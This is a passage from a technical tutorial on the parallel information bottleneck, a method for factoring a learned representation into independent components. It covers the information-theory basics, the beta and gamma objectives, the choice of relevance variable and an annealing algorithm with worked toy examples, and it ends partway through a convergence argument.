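# Factoring a Learned Representation into Independent Components with the Parallel Information Bottleneck

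## What does it mean to factor an internal representation?

Factoring an internal representation means splitting what a system has stored into independent parts that together still hold what mattered in the whole. The system may be a simple agent with a small memory, or a neural network, in which each layer turns its input into a list of numbers. A single internal state in either system often carries several kinds of information. The parallel information bottleneck is a method for separating them. Friedman, Mosenzon and colleagues (2001) introduced it in *Multivariate Information Bottleneck* as one case of a wider framework for clustering data. The method uses information theory, the mathematics of measuring uncertainty in bits.

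An agent moves on a grid with a signal source at the centre. Its only sensor points to the neighbouring cell where the signal is strongest. The agent starts in a random cell of an 11-by-11 square, moves fifteen times, and finishes with its memory in one of eight states. The final state depends on where the agent started, so it is a crude record of the starting cell. In *Organization of the Information Flow in the Perception-Action Loop of Evolved Agents*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2004) evolved such agents to make the record as informative as possible. They then drew a map for each memory state, shading the cells where the agent had probably begun.

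Eight states cannot name 121 cells, so each state stands for a set of cells, and the sets can relate to each other in different ways. They might be eight unrelated patches. The state is then a single label, like a postcode, and anyone who wants to know whether the agent started in the north has to look up the whole label in a table. Or the label might come apart into pieces, with one piece recording the northern or southern half of the square and another recording whether the cell was odd or even on a checkerboard. Klyubin and colleagues reported separable codes in some of their agents and gave these two features as examples. (Two yes-or-no features make only four combinations, so they leave part of an eight-state memory undescribed.)

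Looking at shaded maps works for eight states, but it doesn't measure how independent the pieces are, and it won't work for a network layer with thousands of units. Both problems call for definitions. Throughout, X is the state of the world that the system encodes, M is the internal state, Y is the target that M should be informative about, and T is any new variable computed from M. In the grid example, X and Y are both the starting cell.

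### Information in bits

The **entropy** of M measures how uncertain its value is:

H(M) = Σ p(m) log₂ (1/p(m)),

where the sum runs over all values m. It is roughly the number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions that it takes, on average, to find out the value. A fair coin has 1 bit and eight equally likely states have 3 bits. Unequal states hold less. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, gives the example of a race between eight horses, four of which win with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16 while the other four have 1/64 each. The entropy of the result is 2 bits, so an eight-state memory that visited its states this unevenly would hold no more than a four-state memory that used all its states equally.

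**Conditional entropy**, H(A|B), is the average uncertainty that remains about A after learning B. Timme and Lapish (2018), in *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience*, illustrate it with two "magically linked" coins. Each coin lands heads half the time, but the two match on 80% of throws. Seeing one coin reduces the uncertainty about the other from 1 bit to 0.72 bits (the tutorial gives 0.73).

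The reduction is the **mutual information**:

I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B).

The mutual information between the linked coins is 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits. Mutual information is never negative, and it is symmetric, so B gives as much information about A as A gives about B. It measures any kind of statistical dependence, including nonlinear kinds that an ordinary correlation coefficient can miss, but it does not identify the mechanism. Timme and Lapish point out that we can't tell whether one neuron excites or inhibits another just from knowing that they share 0.05 bits.

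A and B are **independent** if p(a,b) = p(a)p(b) for every pair of values, or equivalently, if I(A;B) = 0. Two fair coins tossed separately have 2 bits of joint entropy and 0 bits of mutual information. Similarly, if each half of a checkerboard has equal numbers of cells of each colour, the half and colour of a random cell are independent.

**Conditional mutual information** is what B adds about A for someone who already knows a third variable C:

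I(A;B|C) = H(A|C) − H(A|B,C).

If A and B are independent flips of a fair coin and C records whether they match, then I(A;B) is 0 bits. But given C, each flip determines the other, so I(A;B|C) is 1 bit.

**Conditional independence** of A and B given C means that I(A;B|C) = 0. If two people watch the same fair coin land and each independently misreports it one time in five, their reports share about 0.10 bits of information because both depend on the coin. Given the actual result, the reports share 0 bits.

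So a third variable can create dependence or remove it, and both effects matter for factoring. Two components computed separately from one memory state M are like the two reports. They are independent given M, but they can still overlap, and in the extreme they could be copies of each other, so independence between components has to be a separate goal.

### What processing cannot add

Whatever a component is, it comes from M, and that puts a ceiling on it. The **data-processing inequality** states that nothing computed from M can tell more about Y than M does:

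I(T;Y) ≤ I(M;Y).

T must depend on Y only through M. Y → M → T is then a Markov chain, meaning that T and Y are conditionally independent given M. The computation of T from M can be arbitrarily complex and can include randomness.

Bédard proves it in a few lines by splitting the information that M and T jointly give about Y in two ways:

I(Y;M,T) = I(Y;T) + I(Y;M|T) = I(Y;M) + I(Y;T|M).

The last term is zero because T adds no information about Y once M is known. Rearranging gives I(Y;M) − I(Y;T) = I(Y;M|T), which cannot be negative. The processing therefore loses exactly the information that M would still add about Y once T is known. With the linked coins, let Y be one coin, M the other, and T a report of M that is wrong one time in five. M carries 0.28 bits about Y and the report carries about 0.10, so 0.18 bits are lost.

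Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, applied the inequality to neural networks. If each layer receives only the previous layer's output, later layers cannot recover information about Y that an earlier layer lost. A connection that skips a layer gives later layers another route to the input, so the inequality no longer holds for the skipped layer alone.

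If someone reports that a component carries more information about Y than the M it came from, either the estimate is wrong or the component had access to something besides M.

### The information bottleneck

The inequality sets the upper limit but doesn't determine what to keep. In rate-distortion theory, an older theory of lossy compression, that choice depends on a distortion function, which specifies in advance how bad it is to replace one value with another. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, objected that the right function is rarely available, and that choosing one arbitrarily means choosing arbitrarily which features count. In their example of speech, a transcript has entropy orders of magnitude lower than the sound wave and keeps all the words, but it discards information needed to recognise the speaker.

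Their proposal was to let a second variable decide. Name a target Y, and measure how good a compressed version T of M is by what it still tells about Y. The **information bottleneck** is the problem of choosing the mapping p(t|m) that minimises

I(M;T) − β I(T;Y).

The first term is the penalty, the number of bits that T keeps about M. The second is the reward, the number of those bits that bear on Y. The trade-off parameter β sets how many bits of penalty one bit of reward offsets.

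The mapping p(t|m) gives the probability of assigning internal state m to each value t of T, and each value acts as a cluster of internal states. If every probability is 0 or 1, each state belongs to exactly one cluster, as in an ordinary partition. In a **soft partition**, a state can belong to several clusters in different proportions, such as 70% to one and 30% to another. This can show overlaps that an ordinary partition would hide. When Friedman and colleagues used a related method to cluster words from online newsgroups, "Clinton" went to two clusters about politics, while "sexual" went to those two and, with lower probability, to one about religion.

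At β = 0 the objective only penalizes the information T keeps about M, so everything falls into one cluster. As β grows without limit, the mapping keeps ever finer distinctions, as long as they bear on Y. Wu, Fischer and colleagues (2019) observe in *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck* that for any β up to 1, the best T carries no information. This follows from the data-processing inequality. T cannot have more bits about Y than it has about M, so with β ≤ 1 the objective can never fall below zero, and a T that is independent of M already scores zero. Above 1, the β at which learning begins depends on the data. In their experiment with images of the handwritten digits 0 and 1, where a fifth of the labels were wrong, accuracy stayed at chance until β passed 3.25. With noisier labels the threshold could be near 500.

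Tishby and colleagues showed that the best mapping has a definite form:

p(t|m) = [p(t) / Z(m,β)] · exp(−β D(p(y|m) || p(y|t))).

The symbols are these:

- p(t) is the overall share of cluster t, that is, Σ p(m) p(t|m) summed over the internal states.
- p(y|m) is the forecast of Y that internal state m supports. It comes from the data and stays fixed.
- p(y|t) is the forecast that cluster t supports, an average of its members' forecasts weighted by how much each state contributes to the cluster.
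- D(p(y|m) || p(y|t)) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p(y|m) log [p(y|m)/p(y|t)] summed over y. It is zero when the cluster's forecast equals the state's own, and it grows as the cluster becomes a worse stand-in. (The logarithm here is the natural one, to match the exponential.)
- Z(m,β) is whatever number makes the probabilities for state m add up to 1. Writing ∝ instead of = leaves it out.

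The formula assigns a state mostly to clusters that are large and that predict Y much as the state does. Two internal states that predict the same distribution over Y have the same cluster probabilities, even if they look nothing alike, because m enters the formula only through p(y|m).

The formula comes from differentiating the objective with respect to each p(t|m), subject to the constraint that the probabilities for each m sum to 1, and setting the result to zero. After rearranging, log [p(t|m)/p(t)] + β D(p(y|m) || p(y|t)) must equal a quantity that depends on m alone, and taking exponentials gives the solution. The divergence comes out of this derivation instead of being chosen in advance. It appears where rate-distortion theory has its distortion function, so Tishby and colleagues suggest treating it as the "correct" distortion for the problem.

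The solution is also circular, since p(t) and p(y|t) on the right depend on the mapping on the left. Tishby and colleagues therefore alternate between computing the mapping from the current clusters and recomputing the clusters from the mapping. They prove that this procedure converges, but not that it always reaches the same solution, so different starting points can give different clusterings.

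The linked coins are simple enough to solve completely. Let M be one coin and Y the other, and let T have two values. Solving the equation numerically gives:

| β | How often T matches M | I(M;T), bits | I(T;Y), bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% (chance) | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 77% | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 95% | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 1.00 | 0.28 |

T stores nothing until β reaches about 2.8. At β = 3, an exact copy of M scores worse than storing nothing, because it uses 1 bit and its information about Y, weighted by β, is only 3 × 0.28 = 0.84 bits. A blurred copy scores very slightly better than either. The method needs soft partitions because partly keeping a distinction is often better than keeping it fully or dropping it. By β = 10 the blur has almost disappeared, and T holds all the information that M has about Y.

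*Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (Kolchinsky and Tracey, 2018) shows that when Y is an exact function of M, the variable being compressed, varying β does not recover the full range of trade-offs between compressing M and predicting Y. In the extreme case, Y = M, the objective reduces to (1 − β) I(M;T). The best T then keeps no information about M when β is below 1 and all of it when β is above 1, while at exactly 1 every T is equally good. Hand-made toy problems tend to have exact rules, so a sudden jump in one of them may be a poor guide to how the method behaves on noisy data.

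### Why one compressed variable is not enough

The bottleneck can report that T keeps 2 bits about the target. It cannot report whether those 2 bits are two separate facts.

A memory with four equally likely states, one for each combination of north or south and odd or even, holds 2 bits. So does a memory with eight states that have the probabilities of Bédard's horses. When Y = M and β is above 1, the bottleneck gives the same result for both, keeping all 2 bits.

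Yet the first memory can be split into two independent readouts, one giving the half and the other the colour, which together recover the state. No pair of fixed readouts can do this for the second memory unless one of them is constant and so carries no information. To tell eight states apart, two independent, non-constant readouts would have to arrange them in a complete table of two rows and four columns, with the same ratio between the upper and lower probabilities in every column. The ratio cannot be 1, because only one state has probability 1/2. One row must therefore have the larger probability in every column. The four states with probability 1/64 are the smallest, so they must fill the other row. The constant ratio would then make the probabilities in the larger row equal, but they are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. Readouts that contain some randomness of their own have more freedom, so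 the definition of a split needs to be exact.

A single T does not show a clean split even when one exists. Mutual information does not depend on how the values are labeled, so T scores the same whether the four combinations are numbered 1 to 4 in any order or written as a pair of features.

Raising β slowly gives an order in which distinctions appear, but it doesn't separate them into independent components. *Phase Transitions for the Information Bottleneck in Representation Learning* (2020) reports that T grows in steps as β increases, and that each step adds a new component of the dependence between input and target, weaker than the earlier ones and orthogonal to them. Orthogonality here concerns correlation, so it is a weaker condition than independence, and every new distinction ends up in the same variable as the old ones.

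The alternative is to compute several variables from M in parallel and make their independence part of what the method optimises. Friedman and colleagues had gene expression in mind as one application. A tissue sample can be healthy or tumorous, and either epithelial or muscle, and both distinctions affect which genes are active. A single set of clusters would need a cluster for each combination, whereas two sets could represent each distinction with a separate variable.

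## What does the parallel information bottleneck optimise?

The parallel information bottleneck computes two components, T1 and T2, from the same internal state M. Together they should carry as much information as possible about Y and as little as possible about M. Friedman and colleagues derive the formula for this aim from two diagrams of the same variables, one showing what each component compresses and the other showing what the components should achieve. The two versions of the formula differ in how heavily they penalise overlap between the components.

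### Two graphs

Each diagram is a **Bayesian network**. Arrows connect some of the variables, and no path along the arrows leads back to where it began. If an arrow runs from A to B, A is a **parent** of B. A probability distribution fits the network if it equals the product of p(variable | its parents) over all the variables.

The **compression graph** (G_in in the 2001 paper) has an arrow from M to T1 and another from M to T2. A third arrow joins M and Y, because the data already relate them. A distribution that fits this graph has the form

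p(y,m,t1,t2) = p(y,m) p(t1|m) p(t2|m).

The data fix p(y,m), so the method can only vary the two mappings p(t1|m) and p(t2|m).

The **target graph** (G_out) describes what the components are for. In its simplest form, it has only two arrows, from T1 to Y and from T2 to Y, meaning that the two components together should predict Y. We call this the **prediction graph**.

In the parallel bottleneck, all the components compress the same variable. Other graphs give other methods. *Bottleneck strata for bounds on probabilities of causation* (Deja, 2026) gives the components different parents. One component compresses survey questions about the sources a student can draw on, and the other compresses questions about how the student uses them. *Deep Variational Multivariate Information Bottleneck* (Abdelaleem, Nemenman and Martini, 2023) uses the names encoder graph and decoder graph, and studies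 a case where two variables each get a component and the components should be informative about each other. The variables might be the activity of thousands of neurons and the angles of an animal's joints.

### From a graph to a sum

To compare the graphs, Friedman and colleagues need a single number for the dependence among several variables. They use the **multi-information**, also known as total correlation:

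TC(A1,...,An) = Σ p(a1,...,an) log₂ [p(a1,...,an) / (p(a1) ··· p(an))].

The multi-information of a set of variables is the sum of their separate entropies minus their joint entropy. For two variables it is the ordinary mutual information, and for any number of variables it is zero only if they are all independent.

When the distribution fits a graph, the numerator is a product of the factors p(ai | parents of Ai). The logarithm then splits into one term per variable, log₂ [p(ai | parents of Ai) / p(ai)], and the average of each term is a mutual information. So

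TC(A1,...,An) = Σ I(Ai; parents of Ai).

In the example of the fair coin and the two reports of it that are each wrong one time in five, the coin has no parents, so it adds nothing to the sum. Each report shares 0.28 bits with the coin, so the multi-information is 0.56 bits. Subtracting the joint entropy, 1 + 0.72 + 0.72 = 2.44 bits, from the three variables' separate entropies, which total 3 bits, gives the same result.

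The sum for the compression graph is I(M;Y) + I(T1;M) + I(T2;M). In the prediction graph only Y has parents, so the sum is I(T1,T2;Y). The prediction graph has no arrows to or from M, so the actual distribution does not fit it, and this second sum is not the multi-information of all four variables. It measures only the information the components jointly carry about Y, the variable they should predict.

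### The β objective

Friedman and colleagues minimise the sum for the compression graph minus β times the sum for the target graph. I(M;Y) is a constant that no choice of components can change, so it drops out, leaving

I(T1;M) + I(T2;M) − β I(T1,T2;Y).

The last term contains the **captured information**, I(T1,T2;Y), which is the information the components jointly provide about Y. The sum of I(T1;Y) and I(T2;Y) would be a poor substitute because it would count the same information twice if the components were identical. Also, if Y recorded whether two independent fair coin flips match, and each component held one flip, the sum would be zero even though the components together determine Y.

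In *Agglomerative Multivariate Information Bottleneck*, Slonim, Friedman and Tishby rearrange the same objective to maximise I(T1,T2;Y) − β⁻¹ [I(T1;M) + I(T2;M)], so β⁻¹ is the penalty for each stored bit. They note that when every internal state belongs to exactly one cluster, I(Tj;M) equals the entropy H(Tj). Uneven clusters have lower entropy, so a larger β⁻¹ favours them. When they sorted 2,000 words into 50 clusters with a single component and β⁻¹ = 0.15, one cluster took in almost half the words, mostly those that carried the least information about which document they came from. With β⁻¹ = 0, the clusters were fairly even.

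### Why the compression cost penalises overlap

Nothing in the β objective mentions I(T1;T2), the overlap between the components. It is there all the same, inside the compression cost. By the definition of mutual information,

I(T1,T2;M) = H(T1,T2) − H(T1,T2|M).

T1 and T2 are conditionally independent given M, so their uncertainties given M simply add:

H(T1,T2|M) = H(T1|M) + H(T2|M).

Without that condition they may overlap, and the joint entropy is smaller than the sum by the amount they share:

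H(T1,T2) = H(T1) + H(T2) − I(T1;T2).

Substituting both lines into the definition gives

**I(T1,T2;M) = I(T1;M) + I(T2;M) − I(T1;T2).**

The two coin reports illustrate it. Each has 0.28 bits about the coin and they share 0.10, so together they have 0.46.

Rearranged, the identity shows what the compression cost consists of:

I(T1;M) + I(T2;M) = I(T1,T2;M) + I(T1;T2).

The method penalises everything that the pair stores about M once, and whatever the components duplicate a second time. Consider the memory with four equally likely combinations of half and colour, and let Y = M. If T1 holds the half and T2 the colour, the penalty is 2 bits. If both components are full copies of M, the penalty is 4 bits. The captured information is 2 bits either way, so the split scores better than the copies on the β objective at every β.

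The objective scores the split no better than a lopsided arrangement in which T1 is a full copy of M and T2 is constant, which also uses 2 bits and captures 2. The identity implies that such an arrangement is never worse. Any pair of components can be replaced by a larger T1, with a separate value for each combination (t1,t2), and a constant T2. This captures the same information and uses exactly I(T1;T2) fewer bits. So the objective alone gives no reason to use two components, but a limit on how many values each component may take does. If T1 and T2 have two values each, neither can hold all four memory states, and the only way to capture 2 bits is to split them.

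Slonim and colleagues' experiment with leukaemia samples relied on this limit. They grouped 72 samples in two ways at once, using the activity of 500 genes as the relevance variable. They set β⁻¹ to zero, so the objective did not penalise stored information or directly penalise overlap between the groupings. But each component had only two values, and a T2 that copied T1 would have captured nothing new. Together, the two groupings kept 21% of the information about the genes. One almost perfectly matched the division between B-cell and T-cell leukaemia. The other picked out 18 samples, nearly all of one leukaemia type and from the bone marrow of patients at the same hospital. Slonim and colleagues describe the groupings as independent and meaningful, but the second may partly reflect where the samples came from.

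### Independence given M and independence outright

The proof used the components' conditional independence given M. This holds even for components that are copies of each other, because the method computes each one from M separately, with its own randomness.

The condition also prevents the pair from storing information about M that the compression term doesn't count. Suppose the two mappings could share a random coin flip. T2 could record the flip, and T1 could record whether the flip matches the memory's half, with heads standing for north. Each component alone would carry 0 bits about M, so the compression term would be zero, but the two together would reveal the half. For components that share randomness, the identity has an extra term, + I(T1;T2|M), which is 1 bit here. Separate mappings make that term zero.

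Full independence, I(T1;T2) = 0, is a goal that the method cannot always reach. The clean four-state memory allows it, but a memory with three equally likely states does not if two yes-or-no readouts must together identify the state. Two such readouts, if independent, would have four combinations with positive probability, and three states can produce only three. If T1 separates state 1 from the others and T2 separates state 3 from the others, each carries 0.92 bits and they share 0.25 bits. The method then has to weigh that overlap against the information it would lose by dropping one readout.

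### The γ objective

The β objective sets the penalty for overlap only indirectly, as part of the compression cost. Friedman and colleagues' other version specifies the desired independence in the target graph. *The Information Bottleneck EM Algorithm* (2012) similarly describes the target graph as representing the independencies "that we are striving for".

For the parallel bottleneck, this target graph, called the **separation graph**, has arrows from both components to M and to Y. It has no arrow between T1 and T2, so the components should be independent. It also has no arrow between M and Y, so M should provide no further information about Y once T1 and T2 are known.

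The real distribution usually breaks at least one of these conditions, so the method measures how far away it is. The distance D(p||G) is the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from p to any distribution that fits the graph G. Friedman and colleagues prove that it equals the multi-information of p minus the graph's sum of information terms. For the separation graph that is

D = [I(M;Y) + I(T1;M) + I(T2;M)] − [I(T1,T2;M) + I(T1,T2;Y)].

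By the identity, I(T1;M) + I(T2;M) − I(T1,T2;M) is just I(T1;T2). Therefore

D = I(T1;T2) + [I(M;Y) − I(T1,T2;Y)].

The bracket is the **lost information**, the part of M's information about Y that the components do not capture. By the data-processing argument, it also equals I(M;Y|T1,T2). The distance therefore has one term for each missing arrow. One is the overlap between the components, and the other is the information M adds about Y once the components are known. Both terms are zero for the half-and-colour split of the four-state memory.

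The objective is the sum for the compression graph plus γ times this distance. Dropping the constant multiples of I(M;Y) gives

I(T1;M) + I(T2;M) + γ [I(T1;T2) − I(T1,T2;Y)].

### How the two objectives differ

Using the identity to separate storage from overlap makes the comparison easier. Each entry below is the weight on one quantity in the objective that the method minimises.

| Objective | Stored, I(T1,T2;M) | Overlap, I(T1;T2) | Captured, I(T1,T2;Y) |
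|---|---|---|---|
| β | 1 | 1 | −β |
| γ | 1 | 1 + γ | −γ |

Under the β objective, the penalty for a bit of overlap is always 1, while the reward for a captured bit grows with β. At β = 10, the penalty is a tenth of the reward. Under the γ objective, the penalty rises with the reward and always exceeds it. At γ = 10, the penalty is 11 per bit of overlap and the reward is 10 per captured bit.

In the three-state memory with Y = M, for example, the choice is between one yes-or-no readout and the overlapping pair. The second readout captures another 0.67 bits, adds 0.92 bits to the compression term and creates 0.25 bits of overlap. The pair is better under the β objective once β passes about 1.4, but under the γ objective only once γ passes about 2.2. If independence is the goal, the γ objective is the better choice, although it may leave out information that the β objective would keep.

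There is also an exact link between the two formulas, and it can mislead. For any one target graph, the γ objective equals (1 + γ) times the compression sum minus γ times the target sum. Dividing by 1 + γ turns it into the β objective with

β = γ/(1 + γ).

*Learning Structured Latent Factors from Dependent Data* (2020) presents the two general forms side by side and uses the same symbol for the target graph in both. But the parallel bottleneck uses the prediction graph as the target for β and the separation graph as the target for γ, so the conversion does not turn one row of the table into the other.

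For example, γ = 3 converts to β = 0.75. With the separation graph in both formulas, the two settings have the same solutions. With the prediction graph, β = 0.75 gives components that carry no information, as in the ordinary bottleneck at any β up to 1. With the separation graph, a large β makes the components keep too much information. That graph has arrows into M as well as Y, so the objective rewards keeping details of M that have nothing to do with Y.

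Friedman and colleagues loosely describe the β version as focusing on the arrows present in the target graph, and the γ version as focusing on those absent from it. With only one component there is no overlap to penalise, and both versions reduce to the ordinary information bottleneck, with γ replacing β in the γ version.

These derivations cancel and combine matching terms, which is valid for exact values but may not be for estimates. Abdelaleem and colleagues replace the compression terms with upper bounds and the target terms with lower bounds, both of which neural networks can compute. They warn that two terms for the same information then no longer cancel, because their bounds are different expressions.

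### Choosing the relevance variable

Both objectives depend on Y, and changing Y can change the components completely. For a trained system there are three obvious candidates.

**M itself.** Every distinction in the internal state then counts equally, and the method only splits. With Y = M the β objective becomes

I(T1;T2) − (β − 1) I(T1,T2;M).

Above β = 1, the method keeps as much of M as the limit on values allows, subject to a penalty for overlap. This suits someone who wants to know how a memory is organised but has no particular use for it in mind. The method also keeps noise, because random fluctuations in M are part of M.

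If Y is the input X, only distinctions that reflect the input count. Klyubin and colleagues measured their agents' memory this way, by how much information it held about the starting cell. When several neighbouring cells tied for the strongest signal, the agent's sensor pointed to one of them at random. The final memory can therefore depend on chance as well as on the starting cell, and using the starting cell as Y gives no reward for recording the chance part.

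If M is an exact function of X, however, there is no such noise to remove. Any information a component carries about M is also information about X, so I(T1,T2;X) = I(T1,T2;M), and setting Y to X gives the same components as setting Y to M. Many neural networks compute their layers without randomness after training. For these networks, focusing the components would require a narrower Y, such as the position of one object in an image.

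When the target is the system's output, the components keep only what helps to predict that output. Suppose an agent with the four-state memory moves left in the northern states and right in the southern ones. One component holding the half captures everything about the move, and the colour is dropped. Suppose instead that the agent moves left from northern odd and southern even cells, and right from the others. Neither the half nor the colour alone helps to predict the move. Together they determine it but take 2 bits, whereas a single component that records which of the two groups the cell belongs to takes 1 bit. The method would choose that component, even though a map of the memory might suggest that half and colour were its natural parts.

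Y, the relevance variable, can also be something outside the system. Deja groups people by what they reported before a treatment, to narrow the range of possible answers to a question about its effects, such as how many people have a good outcome only because of it. Y combines the person's outcome, the treatment received, and whether the study assigned the treatment or let the person choose. In simulations with 1,500 people, the groups achieved 80% to 85% of the narrowing that the full set of reports allowed. They did so even when the reports had a strong pattern unrelated to the treatment's effect, which completely misled an ordinary clustering method that ignored outcomes. When Deja applied that same ordinary method to predictions of Y, the ranges were within 0.003 of the bottleneck's, so the choice of Y mattered far more in these simulations than the choice of clustering method.

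Friedman and colleagues also regard the user's choice of Y as the important difference between the parallel information bottleneck and independent component analysis, an older way of separating data into independent parts.

### More than two components

With k components, M has an arrow to each one, and the components are all conditionally independent given M. The same entropy argument gives

I(T1,...,Tk;M) = Σ I(Tj;M) − TC(T1,...,Tk).

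Multi-information takes the place of the overlap between two components. The β objective becomes

Σ I(Tj;M) − β I(T1,...,Tk;Y),

and the γ objective becomes

Σ I(Tj;M) + γ [TC(T1,...,Tk) − I(T1,...,Tk;Y)].

The sum of the pairwise overlaps can't replace the multi-information, because it can miss dependence among three or more components. In the four-state memory, let T1 be the half, T2 the colour, and T3 whether the cell is in either the northern odd or the southern even group. Any two of these components are independent, so every pairwise overlap is zero, but any two also determine the third. Counted separately, the three components hold 3 bits about the memory, but together they hold only 2. The multi-information is the 1-bit difference.

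## How is a factorization computed?

The best components are computed iteratively, because no formula gives them directly. As with the ordinary bottleneck, setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives an equation that the best mappings must satisfy, and a program can apply that equation repeatedly until the mappings stop changing. With two components, each has its own equation, which also contains the other component.

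### The equation for one component

For the β objective, Friedman and colleagues show that the mapping from M to T1 has to satisfy

p(t1|m) ∝ p(t1) exp(−β d(t1,m)),

with the distance

d(t1,m) = Σ p(t2|m) D(p(y|m,t2) || p(y|t1,t2)),

where the sum runs over the values t2 of T2. The equation for T2 is the same with the components exchanged.

The divergence D compares two forecasts of Y. The first uses the internal state m and t2. Since T2 comes from M, t2 adds no information about Y beyond m, so p(y|m,t2) equals p(y|m). The second uses only t1 and t2. The distance therefore measures how much worse the forecast becomes when t1 replaces m and t2 remains available, averaged over the values of T2 that m can produce.

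In the ordinary bottleneck, the second forecast would be p(y|t1), from t1 alone. The difference matters once T2 holds some information. Suppose, in the four-state memory of half and colour with Y = M, that T2 already holds the colour and m is the northern odd state. If t1 stands for "north", the pair (north, odd) identifies m and the distance is 0. If t1 stands for "odd", the pair (odd, odd) leaves two possible states and the distance is ln 2, or about 0.69, the same as for a t1 that stands for nothing. The ordinary bottleneck would put "north" and "odd" at equal distances from m, because each alone halves the number of possible states. The parallel distance depends only on what t1 adds to T2, so a second record of the colour does not reduce it.

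As in the ordinary bottleneck, β controls how sharply the mapping responds to these distances.

The γ objective leads to a similar equation. Differentiating it puts γ in place of β and adds one term to the distance:

Σ p(t2|m) log [p(t1,t2) / (p(t1) p(t2))].

This term is positive when t1 tends to occur with the values of T2 that m produces. It makes m less likely to map to values of T1 that T2 already predicts, even where those values would not worsen the forecast of Y.

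### A case with a known answer

The four-state memory is small enough to solve by hand, which gives an answer to check the algorithm against. Each state can be written as two bits, the first for the half and the second for the colour, and Y is still M. The score is the value of the β objective, so lower is better.

| T1 | T2 | Compression cost, bits | Captured, bits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
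| first bit | second bit | 2 | 2 | 2 − 2β |
| first bit | first bit | 2 | 1 | 2 − β |
| first bit | constant | 1 | 1 | 1 − β |
| constant | constant | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| all of M | constant | 2 | 2 | 2 − 2β |

The split in the first row has a lower, and therefore better, score than the duplicated bit at every positive β. It beats the single bit when 2 − 2β < 1 − β, or β > 1, and it beats the two constants over the same range. At β = 0.5 the split scores 1 and the constants score 0, so storing nothing is better. At β = 2 the split scores −2, the single bit −1, and the duplicated bit and the constants 0.

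When β > 1, no other arrangement can do better than the split. With Y = M, the objective equals I(T1;T2) − (β − 1) I(T1,T2;M). The overlap, I(T1;T2), is at least 0 bits, and the stored information, I(T1,T2;M), is at most 2 bits, so the score can't fall below 2 − 2β, which the split achieves.

The last row reaches that minimum too, although nothing has been factored. Only the limit of two values per component rules it out and forces the split. (The half and the colour are not the only two bits that would do.)

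The limit on the number of values also has to be tight. Suppose T2 may have three values instead of two. T1 can then record only whether the state is northern odd, which is true a quarter of the time. T2 can identify which of the other three states it is, and take one of its three values at random when the state is northern odd. T2 is equally likely to take each value whatever T1 is, so the two are independent, and together they always identify the state. T1 stores 0.81 bits and T2 stores 1.19, for a total of 2 bits, and the score is again 2 − 2β. The one extra value therefore allows an arrangement unlike two yes-or-no features. In this example, the familiar split depends more on the number of values, which the user sets, than on the trade-off parameter.

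### The algorithm

Friedman and colleagues' procedure repeats the updates at each value of β and increases β gradually, a technique called **deterministic annealing**. The version below updates one component at a time.

1. **Initialise.** Set β close to 0 and give each component a single value, so that neither stores anything.
2. **Duplicate and perturb.** Replace every value t by two copies. For each state m, divide p(t|m) between the copies almost evenly, with a small random tilt that differs from state to state.
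3. **Update T1.** From the current mappings, compute p(t1) and the forecast p(y|t1,t2) for every pair of values. Compute the distances, apply the equation, and rescale so that the probabilities for each m add up to 1. Leave T2 alone.
4. **Update T2** in the same way, using the new T1.
5. **Repeat** steps 3 and 4 until the mappings stop changing.
6. **Detect splits.** If two copies have ended up with the same probabilities for every state, merge them again. If they differ clearly for some states, the value has split, and both copies stay.
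7. **Raise β** a little and return to step 2, starting from the current solution.

The user stops splitting when each component has the chosen number of values, or when further splits bring no real gain. Each component's splits form a tree, with coarse distinctions near the root and finer ones toward the leaves.

The forecast in step 3 is the only quantity that needs both mappings at once:

p(y|t1,t2) = Σ p(y,m) p(t1|m) p(t2|m) / Σ p(m) p(t1|m) p(t2|m),

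where both sums run over m. It is the average of the states' own forecasts, weighted by how likely each state is, given that pair of values.

This example follows the updates to one component, T1, in the four-state memory with β = 2. T2 is exactly the colour, and T1 starts as a poor copy of it with a slight bias towards the north. T1 has two values, a and b, and the table gives the probability of a in each state.

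| | North, odd | North, even | South, odd | South, even | Overlap with T2, bits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90% | 20% | 80% | 10% | 0.39 | −0.62 |
| After 1 update | 72% | 67% | 33% | 28% | 0.002 | −1.11 |
| After 2 | 84% | 83% | 17% | 16% | under 0.001 | −1.35 |
| After 3 | 96% | 96% | 4% | 4% | under 0.001 | −1.77 |
| Limit | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 | −2 |

The first entry's new value depends only on the two odd states, since only they are compatible with T2 = odd. The northern one produces a with probability 0.9 and b with probability 0.1, and the other produces them with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. The probability of the northern odd state is therefore 0.9/1.7 = 0.53 given (a, odd) and 0.1/0.3 = 0.33 given (b, odd). When Y = M, exp(−β d) is this probability raised to the power β, which for β = 2 gives 0.28 and 0.11. Since a and b are equally common overall, the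 new probability of a is 0.28/(0.28 + 0.11) = 0.72.

At the start, T1 mostly records the colour. This adds nothing to the forecasts once T2 is known, so only T1's slight lean towards the north affects them, and a single update makes that lean dominant. The updates of T2 in between change nothing here. T2 never takes the value "even" in an odd state, so with Y = M that value is at an infinite distance from odd states and its probability there stays at zero.

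Zeros of this kind can also trap the algorithm. If T1 started as an exact copy of the colour, the pairs that combine one colour in T1 with the other in T2 would never occur. The equation would then have no forecast for those pairs, and T1 would remain a copy. Starting from soft, slightly random mappings avoids this problem.

### What the updates guarantee

Friedman and colleagues state that updating one component at a time always converges to a **stationary point**, a pair of mappings at which no small adjustment changes the score to first order, but in their 2001 paper they prove this only for β below 1. The proof covers every γ in the γ objective, because each γ converts to a β below 1 when both formulas use the separation graph. For the β objective with the prediction graph, the proof covers only the range in which the best components store nothing.

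For the parallel bottleneck, however, the argument that Tishby and colleagues use for a single component carries over to every positive β. Replace the true p(t1) in the objective by an arbitrary distribution r(t1), and the true forecasts by arbitrary forecasts q(y|t1,t2). This gives

F = Σ p(m) p(t1|m) log [p(t1|m)/r(t1)] + I(T2;M) − β Σ p(y,m) p(t1|m) p(t2|m) log [q(y|t1,t2)/p(y)].

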